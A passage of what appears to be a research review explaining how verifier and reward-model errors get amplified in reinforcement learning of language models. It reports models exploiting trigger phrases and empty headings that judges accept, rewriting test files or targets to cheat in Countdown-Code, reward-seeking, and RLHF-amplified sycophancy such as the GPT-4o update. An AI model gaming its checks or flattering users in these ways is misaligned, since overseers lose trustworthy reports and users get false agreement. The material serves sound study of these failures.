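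Both common and less common phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. The phrase "to the result" occurs naturally in worked addition, so the model learned to use it while learning to add. Eventually the phrase was everywhere, and the reward no longer differed between right and wrong answers.

A phrase's starting frequency mattered much more when the phrase tended to appear in poor answers. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" has almost the same conditional advantage but started out less than half as common as "Reason step by". The phrase faded, and the model learned arithmetic about as well as it would have with a perfect verifier.

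Egashira and colleagues say such phrases fade because the true reward does not reinforce them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the faulty verifier gave full marks to every reply that contained "let me verify". Competition explains the rest, since right answers can spread faster than a less common phrase. Once most replies are right, a reply with the phrase scores barely above average, so training does little more to reinforce it.

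The four examples don't fit the description in Gupta and Joshi's survey, where the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. In descending order of that product, their final rewards are 0.68, 0.72, 0.89 and 0.02, so the two smallest products gave the best and worst results. The advantage and frequency are more useful side by side than multiplied together. The evidence behind them is also thinner than 51 runs might suggest, because each phrase had only one run and none started below 5%. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to a trigger that starts in one reply in ten thousand.

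How reliably a trigger works matters too. When the verifier accepted replies containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's true reward fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error and learned almost normally.

A likely reason is that a wrong reply earns as much reward as a right one if the trigger always works, but only half as much on average if it works half the time. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the difference to a conditional advantage that is too low when the trigger works 50% of the time. But the conditional advantage is defined using a perfect verifier's verdicts, so it does not depend on how often the faulty verifier errs.

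### A smaller error that did more harm

The false positive rate of the verifier that accepted approximate answers rose to close to 100% by about step 50. Nearly every reply then earned a reward, and both models stopped improving.

Egashira and colleagues then cut the tolerance in half. In one version, the verifier accepted wrong answers only if they were too high, and in the other, only if they were too low. Both versions accepted fewer wrong answers than the full tolerance did, yet gave worse results, especially for OLMo.

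Take the sum whose answer is 79.637. With a tolerance of 10%, the verifier accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. A model that can't calculate exactly is most likely to be accepted if it aims for the middle of that range, which is the right answer. If the verifier tolerates only errors that are too high, the range runs from 79.6 to 87.6 and the safest target is about 83.6, which is wrong. The verifier's errors therefore move the incentive away from the right answer when they are all on one side. The one-sided verifier accepts fewer wrong answers, so an engineer who compared the two by false positive rate before training would have chosen it, even though it is more harmful.

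Tolerance had a different effect on the instruction-tuned Qwen model. Its true reward fell at most of the tolerances tested and levelled off only at 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues think this is because the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them taught it little.

Some regular false positives are hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any reply within a certain length range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. The rate rose further for wide ranges and for lengths of around 300, about the length replies reach under a perfect verifier. The models were better at exploiting a length they already tended to produce.

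### Errors that the policy can escape

Regular false negatives tend to fade during training, as the rejected fractions in the first section did. In the arithmetic experiment, rejecting correct answers that used a common formula marker lowered both models' scores by less than a point, because the models learned to format their answers differently.

Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a verifier that rejected every reply in English. At first it rejected almost every correct answer, so its J was close to zero. Training started slowly but did not collapse. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept using English but inserted repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its replies. Both changes let the models earn rewards for correct arithmetic again.

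However, changing style won't help if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions, and the model will learn nothing about those questions. How a model escapes one error can also affect its exposure to others. When the verifier rejected English and also accepted any other reply containing "Certainly", OLMo collapsed completely, while Qwen was only delayed, because its Chinese replies rarely contained the word.

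The results showed the same patterns across three random seeds, and similar ones with two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also interprets the findings as evidence that damage depends on the pattern of errors, not their overall rate. But the researchers chose the triggers themselves and tested only one kind of task. They also tried occasional checks by a perfect verifier as a remedy, which is possible only where someone can build such a verifier.

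### The judge that approved "Thought Process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) caused a similar collapse by accident in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from many subjects. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B, acted as the judge, comparing each reply with a reference answer and responding yes or no. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they tested the finished model on 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its replies consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were other empty openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

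Ordinary tests would have given little warning. The same judge was right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a benchmark for evaluators of this kind. On 500 answers, its agreement with human markers was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those answers came from a model's attempts to solve the problems, so they would seldom have been just a heading. When Zhao and colleagues tested the heading directly, the judge accepted it for 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the question set.

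A judge that scores better on tests can be worse to train against. Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with people was 0.80, lower than the 72-billion-parameter judge's, but across ten empty replies its average acceptance rate was only 12.6%, compared with 66.8% for the larger model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the question and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the reply. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions greatly reduced the errors on mathematics, which fits this idea.

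The judge's preferences don't fully explain why the model settled on one heading. On grade-school mathematics, the judge accepted "Thought process:", "Solution" and the promise to work step by step at almost the same rate, between 90.5% and 90.9%. The model may have settled on one because, as the previous section described, when answers are rewarded equally, the one that gets ahead early tends to take over.

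The run included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. At that weight, by the formula in the first section, a score gap of 0.2 would multiply a behaviour's odds by several hundred million. The formula applies only roughly because the researchers rescaled their rewards, but a penalty this weak could hardly have kept the heading rare. The report covers one run with one pairing of model and judge, so it shows that such a collapse can happen, but not how often.

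### Pattern and rate across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies, reach the same general conclusion that an error's pattern affects the outcome more than its frequency. Random errors usually just delay learning, while false positives that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger tend to do gradual or limited damage. In one study they cite, researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones produced by the model. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were, so the error rate is a reasonable guide to the harm from errors of this kind.

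The survey's conclusion is best read as a warning against relying on the overall rate. An average over all outputs hides how often replies contain a trigger and how often the trigger works, and both rates made a large difference in the arithmetic experiment.

Gupta and Joshi also warn that nearly all published error rates were measured on a fixed set of outputs. They cite a verifier without reference answers that accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% from strong ones. That comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, and they only hypothesise that verifiers with reference answers also get worse during training.

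The evidence comes from a narrow range of systems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results rest on one random seed or one pairing of policy and judge. Because the studies differ so much in set-up, Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of the effects, not their size. They found audits of the verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, but no study that trained an agent against such a verifier to see how the verifier's errors affect training.

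## Does training create the exploitation of errors or inherit it?

A verifier can reward a mistake only after the model makes it, so every exploit starts as something the model does at least occasionally. Some researchers think training only removes the answers that the verifier rejects, and keeps the starting model's mix of correct answers and accepted mistakes. Others think training also changes that mix, and can turn a rare mistake into one that the model makes nearly every time.

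### The filter result

The first view has a proof behind it, which applies to training with a KL penalty. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of output y, and let r(y) be 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier μ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

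$$r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta - \mu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the verifier accepts both a correct answer g and a wrong answer h, training multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels from their ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(h)}{\pi^*(g)} = \frac{\pi_0(h)}{\pi_0(g)}.$$

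Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 5% of the time, and gives an answer that the verifier rejects the other 75% of the time. With β = 0.25, the best policy is correct 76% of the time, makes the accepted mistake 19% of the time and gives a rejected answer 5% of the time. The mistake is nearly four times as common as before, but it still makes up one in five accepted answers, the same share as before. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes training at this optimum as a filter.

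A filter can't lower the true reward if the verifier accepts every correct answer, because filtering then multiplies the probability of each correct answer by at least 1. A fall in true reward is therefore a sign that training has done something other than filter.

A rise in the overall share of mistakes among accepted answers is weaker evidence, because the result holds for each prompt separately. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 90% of the time, and the verifier rejects its other answers. On a second question, 10% of the model's answers are mistakes that the verifier accepts, and it rejects the rest. Mistakes then make up 10% of all accepted answers. If training removes the rejected answers to both questions, that share rises to 50%, even though the mix of accepted answers to each question has not changed.

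### Leaky unit tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang looked for amplification in a set of unit tests that people train on. MBPP consists of short Python problems with about three tests each, and the MBPP+ extension adds about a hundred more per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of the problems, using the original tests in five runs and only the extra tests in another five.

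The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. But when both sets of models were graded with the extra tests on 292 new problems, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

The wrong programs did not become more common either. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could easily explain. Longer runs with two other small models also showed no increase, though for one of them a moderate increase could have gone undetected.

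The errors came from the starting model. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and counted the false positives, which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted which problems would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. For 9 of the 11 most persistent leaks, the typical wrong output was at least as common among false positives before training as after.

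About half of the false positives turned out to be genuinely wrong programs. Others failed for different reasons, such as a faulty extra test.

These runs match the filter result's prediction, but they had no KL penalty and so do not meet its conditions. They also changed the models only modestly, raising accuracy on the new MBPP problems by 2.3 to 2.9 points, so the mix of answers had little chance to shift.

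### Countdown-Code

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found strong amplification in a different programming task. The model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 5 and 8 and a target of 64, for example, it could write (3 + 5) × 8. It writes the expression in one file, and a second file tests it. Because the model can edit both files, it can cheat by changing the target or by making the test accept any expression.

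Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with GRPO. Two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the arithmetic. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* likewise reports that in four games designed to contain loopholes, models often learn to exploit them without being told to.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. In this round, the model learned to imitate worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept only the examples that passed the tests, a common practice that lets through successful cheats along with correct solutions. Fewer than 200 of the remaining 15,599 examples (about 1.2%) were cheats.

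After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%, and both exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. But the rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

Llama-3.2-3B did learn to cheat when cheats made up a larger share of the examples. Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and the model ended up cheating about 80% of the time with each set. The 5% set contained only 100 cheats, fewer than the original set, which suggests that the share of cheats matters more than their number. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same task with 10% cheating examples and also found that the model quickly learned to exploit the tests under RLVR.

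In some of Khalifa and colleagues' models, correct solutions became rarer as cheating became dominant. Filtering alone can't explain this decline, since the tests accept correct solutions. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done in the examples. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target instead. The larger model therefore inherited its kind of cheat from the examples, but training made cheating far more frequent than it was in them.

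### How one prompt affects another

Li and colleagues suggest that the two experiments differ in how many problems each exploit works on. A gap in the MBPP tests lets certain wrong programs pass for one problem, whereas rewriting the test file in Countdown-Code works on every problem.

This matters because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes an answer more probable on one prompt often makes it more probable on others too. Take a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on a share u of prompts and rejects on the rest. Let V be the pass rate, the share of all outputs that the verifier accepts, and suppose it is the same for every prompt. Without division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where it doesn't. If the model gives this answer equally often on every prompt, and updates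 carry over equally between them, the average push is proportional to

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

Suppose half of all outputs pass. A wrong answer that works on 80% of prompts gets a push of +0.3, so it becomes more common everywhere. One that works on 10% of prompts gets a push of −0.4, so it becomes less common even where it earns a reward. The pass rate usually rises during training, so a mistake can spread at first and fade later. For example, once 90% of outputs pass, the push on the first answer is −0.1. A mistake is sure to avoid a downward push throughout training only if it works on every prompt.

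The formula assumes that correct answers don't help each other in this way. That is reasonable when each prompt has its own correct answer and the model has to learn each one separately. In a larger model, a correct method such as long multiplication could also carry over from one problem to the next.

In real models, some prompts also have more influence than others. The general version of the formula gives a prompt more weight if the model often makes the mistake there, or if updates from that prompt carry over strongly to others. When Li and colleagues compared this version with the exact effect of prompts on each other in a small model, it gave the right direction for 93% of averages over prompts but only 70% of individual prompts. The interactions the formula leaves out were about as large as the one it describes.

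### Sixty-four multiplication problems

That small model was a neural network with about 100,000 parameters, which Li and colleagues trained on the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. Its answer was always one of 100 two-digit strings, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from 1 to all 64, without changing the false positive rate.

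The model was initially right 44% of the time. Its hack fraction, the average share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 0.128. After 400 updates, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 when every problem had its own accepted mistake, and rose to 0.160 when all 64 problems shared the same one. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second.

The rise to 0.160 could be chance. Its standard error is 0.050, and one run that reached 0.56 accounts for much of the average. The median run ended at 0.11, slightly below the starting value. At this learning rate, training clearly suppresses separate mistakes much more than a common one. Larger steps greatly increased the common mistake's average rise.

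| Learning rate | Change in hack fraction, separate mistakes | Change in hack fraction, one common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The common mistake did better than the separate ones at every learning rate in the table, but whether either kind grew depended on the learning rate. An engineer therefore can't tell whether training will amplify a mistake just from how widespread it is.

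To check that shared parameters caused the difference, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, identical at the start but trained only on that problem. The number of problems with the same mistake then had almost no effect. Even when all 64 problems had the same mistake, the hack fraction fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 96%.

The outcome also depended on where the model made its mistakes. In the main experiment, initial training had concentrated each mistake on the problems where the verifier would accept it. The researchers also tried a starting model that made one mistake about equally often on every problem, and varied only the problems on which the verifier accepted it. Training then suppressed the mistake even when the verifier accepted it on half of the problems, because the model was penalised for it on the other half.

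A KL penalty brings training closer to the filter result, which isn't always an improvement. With separate mistakes, a penalty weight of 0.3 kept the hack fraction at its starting value instead of letting it fall. Accuracy dropped from 98% to 82%, partly because the penalty preserved mistakes that training would otherwise have removed.

These results also affect which verifier errors are worth fixing first. Li and colleagues started from a model that made both kinds of mistake, and compared fixing one mistake common to all 64 problems with fixing 64 separate mistakes. Each fix removed 64 errors, but fixing the common mistake led to accuracy 8 points higher than fixing the separate ones at a learning rate of 0.001, and 38 points higher at 0.003. Most of the 8-point gap also appeared in a policy with separate parameters for each problem, so only the larger gap is good evidence that sharing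 parameters across problems matters here.

The explanation fits the trigger words in the previous section, since the verifier there accepted "python" on every question. But nobody has measured how the mistakes in MBPP or Countdown-Code carry over between prompts, and some results don't fully fit the explanation. False positives in the MBPP runs stayed level, though the explanation suggests they should fade, and Llama-3.1-8B didn't use a cheat that worked on every problem.

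### The starting mix

A mistake that works everywhere may still fail to spread if the model seldom makes it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out how the starting mix affects the outcome under plain gradient updates. Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log probability of correct outputs, accepted mistakes and rejected outputs, that is, the changes to the parameters that raise each one fastest. The share q grows if

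$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if favouring correct outputs over rejected ones also favours mistakes over correct outputs. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because common mistakes contribute more to each update. The share of mistakes can therefore grow faster as it gets larger.

The simplest case has one prompt, one output of each kind and a separate parameter for each output. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so mistakes grow as a share of accepted outputs only if they already make up more than half of them. The most common of several equally rewarded answers comes to dominate through the same process. When outputs share parameters, mistakes can come to dominate from a smaller initial share. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, accuracy improved when 10% of accepted outputs were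 wrong at the start, improved and then declined when 30% were, and declined throughout when 50% were.

They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits but began with wrong ones, so copying the hint always earned a reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of answers, of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but passed the verifier's check, and 40% failed it.

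If the model had reproduced that mixture on each prompt and training had acted as a filter, about half of its answers would have ended up correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Li and colleagues' explanation may apply here too, because copying works the same way on every prompt, while the correct digits have to be worked out each time.

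### General habits in large models

Large models train in many environments, such as programming, mathematics and web browsing, and some habits earn rewards in all of them. Suppose a training run has enough reinforcement to multiply a behaviour's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and splits it equally among ten environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets a tenth of the reinforcement, which multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. A habit that works in all ten gets the full amount, if its gains carry over between environments. If this general habit starts out a thousand times rarer than the trick, it ends up about eight times as common as the trick. With only two environments, the trick's odds are multiplied by e⁵, or about 150, and the general habit remains about seven times rarer.

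Training can make a behaviour more likely even in situations where the policy never tried it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies games in which a key usually works but the agent sometimes does better by switching to a hammer. In one run, the agent never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. An exploit that training reinforces on some prompts could therefore also appear on prompts where it never earned a reward.

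Cheating can spread in a similar way. Khalifa and colleagues report that models that learned to cheat on Countdown-Code also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They used another language model to detect programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers, so the measured rates depend on that model's classifications. Both tricks differ from rewriting a test file, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one action.

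The effects may spread beyond cheating on tests. Li and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), which found that reward hacking in a company's real training environments generalised into broader misalignment. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment look like honest attempts, so rewarding them may not have the same effect as rewarding behaviour that a model recognises as cheating.

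Beneficial traits can also generalise. OpenAI reports that using reinforcement learning to target such traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover.

Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and supplies it, could be the most general habit. In *Physics of RL*, the toy model in which varied training favours this kind of reasoning, more variety can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. The boundary between runs where reward-seeking takes over and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying variety by a roughly constant factor.

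The o3 experiment described in the first section comes closest to testing this in a large model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) concludes from this experiment that reinforcement learning can produce models that act against their developers' intentions when they expect a higher reward for it. vigji's failed replication on Olmo 3 suggests that RLVR doesn't always have this effect.

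Both experiments compare earlier and later versions of one model, so they can't show whether variety in training was responsible. Trait selection decomposition, as van der Weij and colleagues call the Apollo Research framework for measuring training pressures, is meant to separate such pressures. A direct test would train the same model for the same number of updates on either a few environments or many, then compare how far each version sides with its grader.

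## How does a slight bias in human ratings become a strong habit?

Human raters are less consistent than the verifiers in the last two sections, which mostly accepted a particular mistake every time or never. Given a choice between a blunt correction and a reply that agrees with the user, raters may choose the agreeable one only slightly more than half the time. RLHF can still make agreement a strong habit, because the reward model turns this slight preference into a fixed difference in score, and training acts on that difference repeatedly.

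### From choices to scores

Raters usually choose between two replies, so engineers need a way to turn choices into scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a score r and assumes that raters choose reply A over reply B with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

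Two replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a reply that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time. Engineers train the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply 52.5% of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. The fitted reward gap between the agreeable reply and the other is ln(0.525/0.475), or about 0.1. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of an agreeable reply by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.05, the odds grow by a factor of e², and agreeable replies rise from, say, 30% of the model's output to about 76%. If β is 0.02, the factor is e⁵ and they rise to about 98%, although the raters' preference is still 52.5%.

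| Raters choose the agreeable reply | Reward gap | Final share, β = 0.1 | Final share, β = 0.05 | Final share, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 0.04 | 39% | 49% | 76% |
| 52.5% of the time | 0.10 | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 55% of the time | 0.20 | 76% | 96% | over 99.9% |

These are the shares at the end of training, and a run that stops early covers only part of the distance.

A gap of 0.1 is also small compared with a difference in quality that raters can see. Suppose they choose a correct reply over an incorrect one 60% of the time when both are equally agreeable, which means correctness adds 0.41 to a reply's score. If the two effects add, an agreeable falsehood scores 0.31 less than a blunt correction, and with β at 0.05 training divides the odds of the falsehood relative to the correction by about 450. A slight bias therefore matters most where raters can't tell which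 reply is right, or don't check.

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias. With 100 comparisons, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points, so chance could easily hide a 2.5-point preference. With 10,000, the error falls to half a point, and the reward model can learn the preference accurately. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could push many raters the same way, and that checking how often raters agree would not remove the resulting bias. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper includes a plan for testing it.

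There is better evidence that raters favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF and found that matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined HH-RLHF and two other collections, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the difference varied between collections, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Much of the raters' preference for agreement may therefore be sound judgement, with the harm coming from agreement with false claims.

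### The covariance condition

The worked example gave every agreeable reply the same score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the general case. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user's message conveys. For a given prompt, let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the share of agreeing replies before training. The best policy under a KL penalty changes that share by

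$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(A,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{E\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) among the agreeing replies and the others. All of these averages are taken over the starting model's replies. The covariance is positive if agreeing replies tend to have larger values of e^(r/β), and agreement then becomes more common. In the worked example with β at 0.05, m₁ is 7.39 and m₀ is 1, so the formula gives a rise of 46 points, from 30% to 76%.

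When β is large, e^(r/β) is roughly 1 + r/β, so agreement rises if agreeing replies have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap.

With a smaller β, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are explained so well that they score 3. Agreeing replies score much higher on average, and with β at 1, training raises their share from 30% to 49%. With β at 0.25, their share falls to about 1%, because training shifts most of the probability to the corrections that score 3. A few agreeing replies with very high scores would have the opposite effect.

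Shapira and colleagues also point out that the change is proportional to p(1 − p), and infer that a model confident in its own knowledge barely shifts. This holds for light training, but confidence protects the model less against heavy training. If a model agrees with a false belief 1% of the time, the same reward gap of 0.1 raises that to 7% when β is 0.05 and to 60% when β is 0.02.

### Which rater biases create the gap

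The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting replies comes from comparisons that pair one with the other. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, then average these log odds over all the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the mean reward gap.

Raters can choose agreement most of the time and still produce a negative gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% endorse something so dangerous that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing reply in 54% of comparisons. But the log odds are +0.41 for the first group and −4.6 for the second, so their weighted average is about −0.1.

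The same example shows that the mean gap can be a poor guide to the effects of heavy training. The gap is negative, which suggests that agreement will become rarer, but that happens only if β is above about 10, hundreds of times the values in the table. At any lower value, training drops the dangerous replies and makes the agreeable ones that raters like more common. Someone checking a reward model for sycophancy should therefore compare the averages and also look for kinds of agreeing reply that score well.

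Real choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a weaker result that allows for misfit. If the true and predicted probabilities all lie between 20% and 80%, a bias as small as an average log odds of 0.1 guarantees a positive gap only when the reward model is very accurate, with predictions within 1.6 percentage points of the truth on average.

Balancing the topics in the data doesn't solve the problem, because this bias favours whatever the user already believes. If half the users support a policy and half oppose it, raters can reward agreement with both groups. Shapira and colleagues suggest two causes: raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception. If the second cause matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. This is a conjecture they haven't tested.

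### Tests on three reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the replies.

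Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The figure was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size, and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts. Style may explain part of the gap in scores, since replies written under instructions to support the user may also sound more encouraging or less hesitant, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length.

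They then applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The direction of these changes isn't surprising, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the replies. But the test shows that a gap measured on one model's instructed replies can predict which of another model's ordinary replies will be selected.

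Best-of-N sampling should have a weaker effect than heavy training when the bias is slight. If 30% of replies agree with the user and score 0.1 higher on average than the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the highest-scoring of 100 replies will agree only about 35% of the time.

An RLHF-trained version of the second language model was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the version it started from. This comparison covers one pair of models, so it is weak evidence about RLHF in general.

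The overall rate of agreement can also stay the same while the rates on individual prompts change greatly. Suppose the reward favours agreement by 0.1 on 35% of prompts and correction by 0.1 on the other 65%, and the model initially agrees 30% of the time on every prompt. With β at 0.05, agreement rises to 76% on the first group and falls to 5% on the second, but the overall rate stays at 30%. This calculation treats each prompt separately. In a real model, a habit of agreeing could carry over from prompts where it is rewarded to prompts where it isn't.

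### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right).$$

In the worked example, λ is 0.1 for any value of β. This cancels the reward gap, so the share of agreeable replies stays at 30%. If training would make agreement rarer anyway, λ is zero.

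Many other penalties would also prevent the increase, but Shapira and colleagues prove that this one changes the outcome of ordinary RLHF the least, as measured by KL divergence. The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing reply by the same amount, so it doesn't change the relative odds among agreeing replies or among corrections. The model can still learn to write clearer or kinder replies of either sort.

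The penalty doesn't reduce the sycophancy that the model started with. It also requires a detector that recognises both a false belief and a reply that endorses it, which is hard when the reply endorses the belief by leaving something out. A policy trained against this detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

Calculating a penalty for each prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty that holds the average rate of agreement steady. In the example with two groups of prompts, the average hardly changes, so this version would apply almost no penalty and leave agreement at about 76% on a third of the prompts. They didn't test the correction in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score made best-of-N selections less sycophantic.

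### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known production case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT service. The company finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had started to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a user whom the model praised for claiming to be both a god and a prophet.

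The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

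A modest change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose agreement scores 0.1 lower than correction on the main signal but 0.3 higher in user ratings. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, agreement scores 0.02 lower overall. If they count for 30%, it scores 0.02 higher. With β at 0.02, a model that starts at 30% agreement would end at 14% in the first case and 54% in the second. These figures are invented, because OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

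The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trials relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so they probably had the same bias as the new reward, and a test with that bias can't show that training has amplified it.

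The episode fits the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, including their guess about people who rate replies to their own prompts. It doesn't confirm the mechanism, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a comparison in which only the user ratings changed.

### When more optimisation lowers quality

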